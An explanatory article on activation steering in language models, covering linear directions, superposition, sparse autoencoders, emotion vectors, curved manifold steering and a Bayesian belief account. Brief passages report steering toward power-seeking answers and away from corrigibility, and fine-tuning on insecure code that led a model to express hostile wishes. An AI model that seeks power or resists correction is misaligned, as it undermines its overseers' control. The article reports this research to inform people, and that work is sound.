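On LLaMA-2, the method worked as the algebra predicts. The text "Long live the" normally continues with "king". As Park and colleagues added more of the gender vector, "queen" became the most probable next word and "king" dropped out of the top five, while the odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed. They also used the direction from French to Spanish as a probe, and it separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the gender direction did not. Building a direction from word pairs avoids a problem with training a probe on such passages, which is that the probe might also pick up accidental patterns, for instance if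 the French passages were more often about men.

The discovery about language models is that one direction works for so many pairs of words. The constant shift is arithmetic and would hold for any vector in any model that ends in a softmax. Park and colleagues also offer as evidence that most of their 27 concepts were nearly at right angles under the causal inner product. This is weaker evidence, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it should not.

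Word pairs also cover only some of the attributes that people want to control. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no pair of tokens like "king" and "queen", and that a single pair may differ in several concepts at once. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extended the definition to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. That work also concerns the last layer.

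### Earlier layers

Most steering happens in the middle of the network, where the derivation does not apply. Write F for everything the remaining layers do to a hidden state. Adding αv at an earlier layer changes the final hidden state by

F(h + αv) − F(h)

The argument for the last layer does not carry over to F, because F does more than multiply its input by a fixed matrix, so the change is not the same for every h. Attention weights depend on the hidden states, feed-forward blocks contain a non-linear function, and the model rescales the state before every block. The residual stream carries αv itself up to the last layer, so that part of the shift stays constant apart from the final rescaling, but everything the blocks add in response to v depends on the context.

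Lee and colleagues report that for sentiment, toxicity and political leaning, both probes and steering vectors work best in the middle layers. In a study of six attributes, including sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) and refusal, the best layer was the 15th of 28. The argument above would lead one to expect steering to work best at the end of the network and to get worse towards the start, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) traces linear structure to training with a softmax and a penalty for improbable next tokens, but this argument also covers only the last layer.

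Part of the mismatch may arise because the effect of a vector added at a middle layer can vary with the sentence, while the effect of one added at the last layer cannot. This dependence on context means the proof does not hold, but it may also be why the method is useful.

Whether an attribute looks linear can also depend on how the researcher describes it. Lee and colleagues cite a small transformer, studied by Neel Nanda and others in 2023, that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy in the fourth of seven layers. Colour had looked non-linear only because the network represented ownership. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis, but the hypothesis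 can become very hard to refute if researchers are free to keep redescribing the attribute.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model surely distinguishes more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic proposed that networks fit in extra concepts by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. It works as long as few concepts are active at once, because the small overlaps between directions then add up to little. The paper also popularised the term "linear representation hypothesis".

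The size of the overlaps is easy to estimate. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d, positive or negative. For 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, or about 0.016. Now suppose 100 concepts are active, each with a strength of 1, and a probe looks for another concept that is absent. It ought to read 0, but it picks up 100 small overlaps. Since about half are positive and half negative, they mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of their number:

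√100 × 0.016 ≈ 0.16

The probe outputs about 1 when a concept is present, so an error of 0.16 is tolerable. With 1,000 active concepts, the error would reach about 0.5, and the probe would often be wrong.

On this view, the same overlaps explain why steering gives imperfect control. Adding a vector of strength 5 moves a typical unrelated concept, whose cosine with the vector is about 0.016, by 0.08. Among 100,000 random directions, the closest would have a cosine of about 0.07 and move by 0.35. Real directions are also not random. Park and colleagues found that related concepts, such as different verb forms, overlapped noticeably even under an inner product designed to separate concepts. A formality vector will therefore probably disturb politeness more than geology. On this account, side effects grow in proportion to steering strength, and overlaps between concepts may also make results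 unstable from one input to the next.

If hidden states are sums of a few directions from a very large set, it should be possible to recover the set. A sparse autoencoder attempts this. It is a small network that researchers train on millions of hidden states, without labels. For a hidden state h it computes a list of strengths f and then rebuilds the state from them:

f = ReLU(W·h + b)

ĥ = c + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + f_n·d_n

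ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, W, b and c are learned, and d_1 to d_n are the learned directions, often tens of thousands or more. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n)

With the length of each d_i fixed, the penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so each hidden state becomes a sum of a few directions. Researchers then look at the texts in which a given strength is high and try to name the concept. To steer the model, they raise that strength, which adds more of d_i. In the best-known case, from 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they raised its strength, the model kept bringing the conversation back to the bridge.

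A good reconstruction does not establish the hypothesis, because an autoencoder produces a sum whether or not the network works with sums. The bridge experiment is better evidence because it changed the output, but it tested only one of a great many directions. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how confidence in the method declined. Different teams obtained different sets of directions from the same model. A direction that supposedly meant "God" could also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring passages, or to text unrelated to religion.

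In autumn 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questioned superposition. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on his work, quotes his argument that researchers misread the classic evidence for the arbitrary packing of concepts. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles", the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity, had one main function. Other interpretability researchers were less impressed than the early headlines suggested. Even if Cammarata is right, models can still be steered by directions, because a neuron with a single function still writes a fixed vector into the residual stream. A large model has far more neurons than its residual stream has entries, so those vectors must overlap.

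### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model. For each emotion, they had the model write short stories about a character who feels it, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the hidden states of each emotion's stories from the 50th token onwards and subtracted the average over all emotions. Because every emotion used the same topics, differences in subject matter should largely cancel.

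They then removed whatever the vectors shared with the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text. This takes out some of the unwanted differences that a mean difference includes.

The vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues varied only the dose in messages such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the readings for different emotions changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous. The "desperate" vector, when multiplied by the unembedding matrix, raised the logits of "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raised those of "grief" and "lonely".

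To test whether the vectors could also change behaviour, the researchers wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud the elderly. They asked the model to choose between every pair of activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They then used the answers to compute an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. These scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the activities' readings on the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with their readings on the "hostile" vector.

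They then steered the model by adding one emotion vector per trial, across several middle layers, to the tokens that named half of the activities. Each vector was scaled to half the average length of a hidden state. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that had won half its comparisons against an equal rival would now win about 77% of them with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" one.

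Adding such a long vector might disturb the model in ways unrelated to emotion, but a general disturbance would not explain why the size and sign of the effect varied with the emotion. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering with each vector correlated at 0.85 with the correlation Sofroniew and colleagues had measured for it before steering. This is strong evidence that directions can be used both to read attributes and to change them, particularly since the vectors came from stories about fictional characters and worked on multiple-choice questions. It is weaker evidence that the vectors are 35 separate controls, because many of the emotions differ in how pleasant they are, and a single direction from pleasant to unpleasant could produce much of the pattern.

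### Steering with 512 concepts

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) tested a much wider range of attributes. Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and two colleagues published it in *Science* in February 2026. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the paper's 512 concepts fell into five classes: fears (of marriage or buttons, for example), kinds of expert, moods such as "detachedly amused", fondness for particular places, and personas such as Ada Lovelace.

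For each concept, the researchers compared the hidden states of about 100 related prompts with those of 100 unrelated ones. They used a recursive feature machine rather than the mean difference. This method fits a flexible classifier to the hidden states, finds the directions to which the classifier's output is most sensitive, gives those directions more weight and fits the classifier again. The result is still a single vector per layer, which the program adds to the hidden states at every token.

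Beaglehole and colleagues found that newer and larger models were easier to steer. Their 512-concept comparison used only three Llama models, too few to separate the effect of size from that of better training, but it suggests that linear structure persists as models grow and improve. They also set two concepts at once by combining vectors, as expected if hidden states are sums of such vectors.

The most telling result is that vectors learned from English prompts also steered answers in other languages. A vector that only raised the probability of certain English words could not have done this. The direction must affect something the languages share, which later layers must then turn into French or German words.

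However, researchers do not yet know how best to find and apply a concept's vector. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) describes five methods for extracting one, including the mean difference, logistic regression and the recursive feature machine. According to UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*, Beaglehole's team wants to adapt the intervention to the input, which suggests that no single fixed vector is ideal for every text.

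### Sums that preserve word order

Moods and personas affect a whole text, but much of a sentence's meaning depends on who does what to whom. A plain sum of concepts loses this information. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use the example "cats chase dogs". If its hidden state were vector("cats") + vector("chase") + vector("dogs"), "dogs chase cats" would have the same hidden state, because the order of addition makes no difference.

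Their solution combines each word with its role in the sentence before adding anything up. Each word has a vector f, each role has a vector r, and the tensor product f ⊗ r lists every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. The hidden state is then

h ≈ W(f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + …) + b

where W is a learned matrix and b a learned constant vector. Let "cats" be (1, 2) and "dogs" (3, 1), and let the roles of subject and object be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Leaving out the verb and W, "cats" as subject becomes (1, 2, 0, 0) and "dogs" as object becomes (0, 0, 3, 1), which add up to (1, 2, 3, 1). "Dogs chase cats" gives (3, 1, 1, 2). The plain sum is (4, 3) for both.

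McCoy and colleagues call their method for fitting this formula DISCOVER, and they tested it most thoroughly on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model did arithmetic, solved syllogisms, predicted the output of short programs and rewrote sentences, for example in the passive. At every layer, they replaced the model's hidden states for the variable part of the input with vectors computed from the formula. The model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

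They then edited parts of the sum. To move "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as an object adjective and added the one for "polite" as a subject adjective. If the edit worked, the model continued as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives worked 98% of the time, and moving prepositional phrases 89%. Changing a number in an arithmetic expression, so that −2 + 3 × −4 became −2 + 8 × −4, produced the new answer 98% of the time. The average over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

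The edits are additive, like ordinary steering, but they do not use one fixed direction per attribute. In the small example, moving "cats" from subject to object means adding (−1, −2, 1, 2), while moving "dogs" means adding (−3, −1, 3, 1), so no single "make it the object" vector works for both. The researchers also had to change many tokens at once. Editing only the word in question worked almost as well for replacing it with another word, but much less often for moving it to a new role.

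*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) argues that natural language has far too many combinations, such as "cats as subject", for the model to have a separate direction for each, as a defender of plain directions could propose. McCoy and colleagues tested the idea of separate directions by fitting their formula without certain combinations, such as all sentences with "scientist" as the subject. The formula still predicted the vectors for the missing combinations well above chance, which would be impossible if each had an arbitrary direction of its own. Even in the Othello model, the standard example of simple linear structure, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* finds that the directions for individual squares break down into a part for the square and a part for the colour.

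DISCOVER is good evidence that hidden states are sums, and evidence against the simplest idea of what the terms are. It did not test tone or sentiment, and a single direction may well be enough for an attribute of the whole text. But if a user wants a scene with an angry customer and a calm clerk, adding an anger vector and a calm vector at every token does not specify who has which emotion. The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 have this limitation. Sofroniew and colleagues found that they represent whichever emotion matters at the current token and keep no lasting record of what any one character feels. The model can still distinguish the characters' emotions by using attention to retrieve information from the tokens where each emotion appeared.

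## The view that attributes lie on curves and surfaces

Some researchers think attributes in general resemble the weekday circle, the best-known exception to the linear representation hypothesis. On their view, the hidden states for an attribute's values form a manifold. The manifold is a smooth curve if one number specifies the value, as with a person's age, and a curved surface if it takes two or more numbers. A steering vector moves the hidden state in a straight line, so a long push can take it off the manifold, into mostly empty space, and give the later layers a state unlike any that ordinary text produces.

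### From Monday to Thursday

Place the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Thursday, three sevenths of a turn further on, is at about (−0.90, 0.43). Steering halfway from Monday to Thursday in a straight line leads to

½ · (1, 0) + ½ · (−0.90, 0.43) = (0.05, 0.22)

This point is 0.22 from the centre and doesn't correspond to any day. The nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are each 0.81 away, and the furthest, Saturday, is 1.22 away. Neighbouring days on the circle are 0.87 apart. A state halfway along the circle would lie between Tuesday and Wednesday at the normal distance from the centre.

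"Three days later" has no fixed vector either. The vector from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43). Adding it to Thursday gives (−2.80, 0.87), almost three radii from the centre, instead of Sunday's position at (0.62, −0.78).

### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar sums with months, letters and people's ages. They took hidden states from layer 28 of 32 and fitted a curve in three steps:

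- Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, reduced each state from 4,096 numbers to 64.
- They averaged all states with the same correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday.
- They drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve built from short cubic pieces, through the averages in their known order. Weekdays and months gave closed loops, letters and ages open curves.

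They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. The outputs also formed a loop, because when the model answers "Friday", it gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

If the two curves match, answers that are far apart on one should be far apart on the other. The first two columns of figures below show how well distances between hidden states correlate with distances along the output curve. The last two show how far the outputs strayed from the output curve in the steering test, added up over the whole route.

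| Answers | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Both curves pass through the same answers in the same order, so lengths along them would agree closely even if the gaps between neighbours had little in common. The near-perfect correlations are therefore less informative than the low figures for straight lines. For ages, the straight-line distance between two hidden states is a poor guide to how far apart the answers are.

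The steering test is better evidence. For every pair of answers, Wurgaft and colleagues chose 50 points along the curve and 50 along the straight line, replaced the model's hidden state with each one, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. The probability moved through the answers in order along the curve, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, but jumped between non-adjacent answers along the line, which they call "teleportation". Near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

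Softmax alone can produce such a jump. At the last layer, ignoring the final rescaling, a state halfway between two others gives every token a logit halfway between its two logits. Each token's probability is then proportional to the square root of the product of its probabilities at the two ends. Suppose that when a model answers "Monday", it gives Monday a probability of 0.9, each neighbouring day 0.04, each day two steps away 0.008, and each day three steps away 0.002. Suppose "Thursday" follows the same pattern. At the midpoint, Monday and Thursday have probabilities of 0.29 each, and Tuesday and Wednesday only 0.12 each. Neither Tuesday nor Wednesday is the most probable day at any point between the two states. But if the probabilities shrank by a larger factor with each further day, as in a bell curve, Tuesday and Wednesday would be the most probable at the midpoint.

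Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They started with a route along the output curve and had an optimiser search for hidden states that would produce those outputs. The resulting routes scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months and 0.78 for letters, where 1 means that the route lies exactly on the curve fitted to the hidden states. Straight lines scored 0.42, 0.32 and 0.23. For ages, the route scored only 0.47, against 0.24 for a straight line. The optimiser aimed only to match the outputs, so the fact that its routes partly followed the curve is good evidence that the curve matters to the layers above.

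The geometry can come from the prompt rather than from training. In another test, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with the words along a random walk. The hidden states came to lie on a curved sheet. Moving a hidden state along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted grid position in that dimension and barely affected the other.

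The curve and the line begin and end at the same two states in all these comparisons. Steering puts the model at a single point, so someone who only wants Thursday can use the straight line at full strength. The curve matters to someone who wants a value in between, or who wants one vector to work from many starting points. Even the curve may not provide a continuous range of values, since Gupta and colleagues found that the weekday circle behaves like seven separate states.

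### A model's estimate of an average

A manifold can also represent something the model has inferred from its prompt. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number matched that curve. The match is easy to check because this model has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999.

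The researchers varied the average from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 100. The hidden states formed a bent curve. To move the model's estimate from 300 to 500, they added half the mean difference between the states for 700 and those for 300. The predictions centred on 500 but spread far more widely than before. When the researchers instead moved the states along a fitted spline, the spread stayed close to 100.

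Curvature alone does not fully explain the widening, since these states came from the last layer. Averaging the logits of two perfect bell curves of equal width gives a third bell curve of the same width, centred halfway between them. The widening probably arises because the model's predictions depart from a bell curve far from the average, or because the states are rescaled before the unembedding.

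The model also produces a wide spread without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues changed the average of the numbers in a list from 300 to 700 partway through, the predicted average adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. A wider spread is sensible while it is still unclear which average applies. Steering in a straight line moved the model's state off the curve formed by states with a spread of 100, but it may still have reached a region that the model uses when it is uncertain. Whether a steered state counts as unnatural therefore depends on which natural states the researcher compares it with.

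### Where the curves come from

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles and curves to a regularity in text. How often two months occur near each other depends almost entirely on the time between them. January and March, for example, co-occur about as often, relative to chance, as June and August. The pattern is the same for every month, so shifting every month forward by one should leave the arrangement of their vectors unchanged, and a circle is the simplest arrangement with that property.

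The proof concerns word embeddings, which are vectors learned only from how often words co-occur. For each pair of words i and j, let

M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i · P_j))

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words near each other and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of each word alone. Earlier work had shown that the embeddings reproduce the dominant patterns in this table, its leading eigenvectors. If every entry depends only on the distance between i and j around a cycle, these patterns are sine and cosine waves. Month i then has the vector

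(a_1 cos θ_i, a_1 sin θ_i, a_2 cos 2θ_i, a_2 sin 2θ_i, …)

with θ_i = 2πi/12. The first two entries trace a circle. The later ones add faster waves with smaller amplitudes, so that the curve ripples in further dimensions. Years do not wrap around, and for them the same reasoning predicts an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of large language models, although the proof does not cover the latter.

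They then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, and the circle remained. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and a month's co-occurrences with them are enough to place it in the year.

The theory also explains why linear probes can succeed on curved representations. A weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, so a linear probe can read the year from a state on a rippled curve.

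This theory suits months and years because no point in either sequence is special. But sentiment has a neutral point, and strong feelings may co-occur in ways that mild ones do not, so the argument from symmetry does not predict what shape sentiment should have.

### Tone and sentiment in free text

In the cleanest cases, the answers are all one token long and come in a known order. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that abstract concepts such as refusal and sycophancy remain untested. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) present a method in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that needs no labelled averages or prescribed order, but they too tested it on arithmetic with short answers.

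Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, tried curved steering on tone. Their method first converts a hidden state into new coordinates that include squares and products of its entries. A curve can become straight in such coordinates. For example, the circle x² + y² = 1 becomes the straight line u + v = 1 if u = x² and v = y². The method then moves the state in a straight line in the new coordinates, converts the result back approximately, and restores whatever part of the original state the conversion lost. As a result, the hidden state moves along a curve, in a direction and by an amount that depend on where it started.

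On multiple-choice questions this usually worked better than a mean difference. In Llama 3.2 1B, curved steering raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points and straight steering by 16. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the gains for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, were 93 and 2 points. For tone, Raval and colleagues had another language model score free-text replies from 0 to 100. The average increases over unsteered replies were:

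| Tone | Llama, straight | Llama, curved | Phi, straight | Phi, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rude | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excited | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sad | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Curved steering won three of the eight comparisons, lost four and tied one. On the multiple-choice questions, straight steering moved Phi by less than three points on all four behaviours, yet it changed the model's tone by 61 points or more, so it may have been poorly set up for those questions. And because Curveball steering adapts to each hidden state, its gains may come from that adaptation rather than from following the curve.

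The results may be mixed partly because emotions are arranged differently from weekdays. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B name the emotion in Reddit comments. For each pair of emotions, they trained a probe on the hidden states to tell the two apart and used its accuracy as the distance between them. The emotions formed a V, with neutral at the point and positive and negative feelings along the two arms. Psychologists find a similar shape in people's ratings of emotions, because both very pleasant and very unpleasant feelings tend to be more intense.

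Choi and Weber measured how strongly the arrangement bends by taking the distance between two emotions along a path through their neighbours and dividing it by the straight-line distance. Excluding the highest and lowest tenths of the values, the ratio ran from 1.00 to 1.80 in Gemma and from 0.80 to 1.42 in Mistral. They conclude that the space is "almost Euclidean", meaning nearly flat. The upper values are not small, since the ratio for half a circle is 1.57. The measure is rough, though, because some ratios fall below 1 and no true path can be shorter than a straight line.

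They also steered Llama-3-70B-Instruct while it answered the prompt "Write one sentence." One method pushed directly towards joy or anger. The other combined a push towards neutral with a push from neutral to the target, in the hope of following the V. Three people rated 20 sentences per condition from 1 to 10:

| Steering | Pleasantness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Joy, direct | 7.88 | 8.68 |
| Joy, by way of neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 |
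| Anger, direct | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Anger, by way of neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 |

The direct push clearly controlled the emotional tone, but the angry sentences were mostly garbled profanity. The detour raised the share of recognisable words in these sentences from 46% to 53% but did not make them more coherent. This is a weak test of the manifold view, because adding two fixed vectors to the same hidden state is the same as adding their sum, which is another straight push.

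Other studies find different shapes. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each of 27 emotions as its mean difference from neutral text, using the same collection of Reddit comments as Choi and Weber. They looked for two axes in these vectors: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to agitated. The emotions formed a rough circle on this plane, with distances from the centre varying by about a quarter in Llama 3.1 8B. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) describes a continuous band from negative emotions through neutral to positive ones. The shape seems to depend partly on how researchers extract the vectors and measure the distances between them.

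Steering in a straight line worked even though the emotions lie on a circle. Sun and colleagues steered Llama on 130 neutral prompts and had a separate model rate the replies. Pushing towards pleasant raised valence by up to 0.75 on a scale from 1 to 5, and pushing the other way lowered it by up to 0.73, with steady changes in between. A straight line from misery to delight can pass through calm or neutral text, which is ordinary, whereas one across the weekday circle passes through a region that matches no day. Both pushes also raised arousal, by 0.49 and 0.22, as one would expect from the V-shaped relation between valence and arousal, so valence was not a fully separate control.

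### Short distances

Defenders of directions can also reply that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. On the weekday circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Tuesday is 0.90 of the radius from the centre, compared with 0.22 for Monday to Thursday. For a short step of length s, the gap between the line and a circle of radius R is about s²/(8R), so halving the step cuts the gap to a quarter. A small change, such as making a letter slightly warmer, may need only a step too short for the curve to matter.

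The best evidence for this reply comes from *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026), a study that favours curves. The researchers collected hidden states from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for about 2,000 personas, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict. These states varied along 15 to 23 dimensions and had no natural order, so the researchers linked each persona to its nearest neighbours. They then steered between two personas along the shortest chain of links, smoothed into a curve. The model produced at least 20 turns of dialogue at ten points along each route.

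For the quarter of pairs whose routes bent most, the curved method produced more consistent characters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average similarity between replies at the same point was 0.72, against 0.58 for straight lines. Human raters also rated the curved method's dialogues somewhat more natural, at 3.82 out of 5 against 3.41. For the quarter of pairs with the straightest routes, all the methods did about equally well.

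The reply still means abandoning the idea that one direction works for the whole range of an attribute. If the manifold bends, the best direction depends on the text's current position on it. Sarfati and colleagues saw this with their number lists. A probe trained to distinguish an average of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve, even though separate probes could recover the average well throughout the range.

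## The view that steering changes what the model believes about its text

A third view tries to explain why moving a model's hidden states changes a text in so many ways at once, whereas directions and manifolds only describe where those states lie. To predict the next word, a model needs some estimate of the kind of text it is processing. A letter that opens with a missed delivery, for example, is probably a complaint, and complaints have their own adjectives, verbs and subject matter. On this view, hidden states carry that estimate, examples in the prompt are evidence about the kind of text, and a steering vector changes the assumptions the model starts from. Researchers call the estimate a belief, meaning only probabilities, such as 0.9 for "complaint" and 0.1 for "joke".

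### Learning from examples as inference

The view grew out of attempts to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a prompt that calls Albert Einstein German and Mahatma Gandhi Indian, then begins "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Such lists are rare in ordinary text, where "Mahatma Gandhi" seldom follows "German", but short biographies usually give a name, a nationality and then an occupation. A model that can continue biographies only has to recognise that the examples share this pattern.

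In this account, the prediction is an average over possible kinds of text, or latent concepts c:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Here x is the prompt, y is the next token, and p(c | x) is the belief in concept c given the prompt. Xie and colleagues proved that if each training document comes from a hidden Markov model determined by the document's concept, the belief settles on the right concept as examples accumulate in the prompt. The weight on wrong concepts falls roughly exponentially with the number of examples, provided the examples distinguish the concepts well enough to outweigh the unnatural transitions from one example to the next.

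The proof treats the model as a perfect copy of its training distribution. On a small artificial dataset, transformers and an older kind of recurrent network both learned from examples in the prompt, so this ability does not require attention. Larger models learned better from examples than smaller ones that predicted the training data equally well, which a theory about the training data alone cannot explain.

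Gradual improvement with more examples is weak evidence for this account. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) mentions a rival account that also predicts gradual adaptation, in which the network implicitly performs gradient descent, making small corrections like those made in training. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) proposes that a search among separate concepts could also produce sudden changes.

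### Why one vector could change a whole style

Exact control by Bayes' rule requires adding different amounts to the logits in every context, and a fixed vector does not contain those amounts. It may not need to if it raises p(c | x) for one concept, because the rest of the network would then supply p(y | x, c), which it learned in training.

Suppose a model gives a review a 30% chance of being positive, and a steering vector adds 2 to the log odds of "positive", which raises the chance to 76%. Suppose also that after "The food was", the word "good" has a probability of 0.4 in positive reviews and 0.1 in negative ones. Steering then raises its overall probability from 0.19 to 0.33. After "The food was not", suppose "good" has a probability of 0.05 in positive reviews and 0.3 in negative ones, and for simplicity the chance of a positive review before steering is still 30%. The same vector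 now lowers the overall probability of "good" from about 0.23 to 0.11. A fixed list of bonuses and penalties for words could not produce both changes.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes a similar argument about characters. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a model has to represent what each of them wants. On this account, later training turns the model into an assistant by selecting and refining one character from a large repertoire. The paper cites experiments in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it express hostile wishes in unrelated conversations, which makes sense if the code is evidence about the sort of character who would write it.

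They also cite work on directions for traits such as sycophancy. System prompts, examples and fine-tuning all moved hidden states along these directions, and adding the directions changed the trait. We would expect this if prompting and steering act on the same quantity.

### The belief equation

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the idea into an equation. Take one concept c, such as a persona, and let c′ stand for its absence. Bayes' rule gives

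log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The left-hand side is the log odds of the concept. The prior log odds, log [p(c) / p(c′)], represent the belief before any evidence, and the remaining term is the evidence from the prompt. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns log odds into a probability, so log odds of −4, 0 and 2 become 0.02, 0.5 and 0.88.

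Now let the prompt contain N questions, each with the answer the persona would give. If every answer counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. But earlier experiments had found that models gain less from each further example, with the loss on the nth example approaching its floor as A/n^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up these terms gives approximately

A · (1 + 1/2^α + … + 1/N^α) ≈ γN^(1−α), with γ = A / (1 − α)

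This discount comes from observing models, since Bayes' rule itself would let such evidence grow in proportion to N.

For steering, Bigelow and colleagues assume the linear representation hypothesis. If the hidden state's component along the concept's vector d determines the log odds, adding m·d raises them by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. Here m is the steering strength, since α now stands for the exponent. Because the shift does not depend on the prompt, they treat it as a change in the prior. With b for the original prior log odds, the equation becomes

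log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where a measures how strongly the vector affects the belief. The probability that the model gives the persona's answer is the sigmoid of this sum. The answer becomes more likely than not when the log odds reach zero, at the tipping point

N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values a = 2, b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the unsteered model needs (4 / 0.5)² = 64 examples to reach the tipping point. Steering with m = 1 reduces this to (2 / 0.5)² = 16. The probabilities of the persona's answer are:

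| Examples in the prompt | No steering | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

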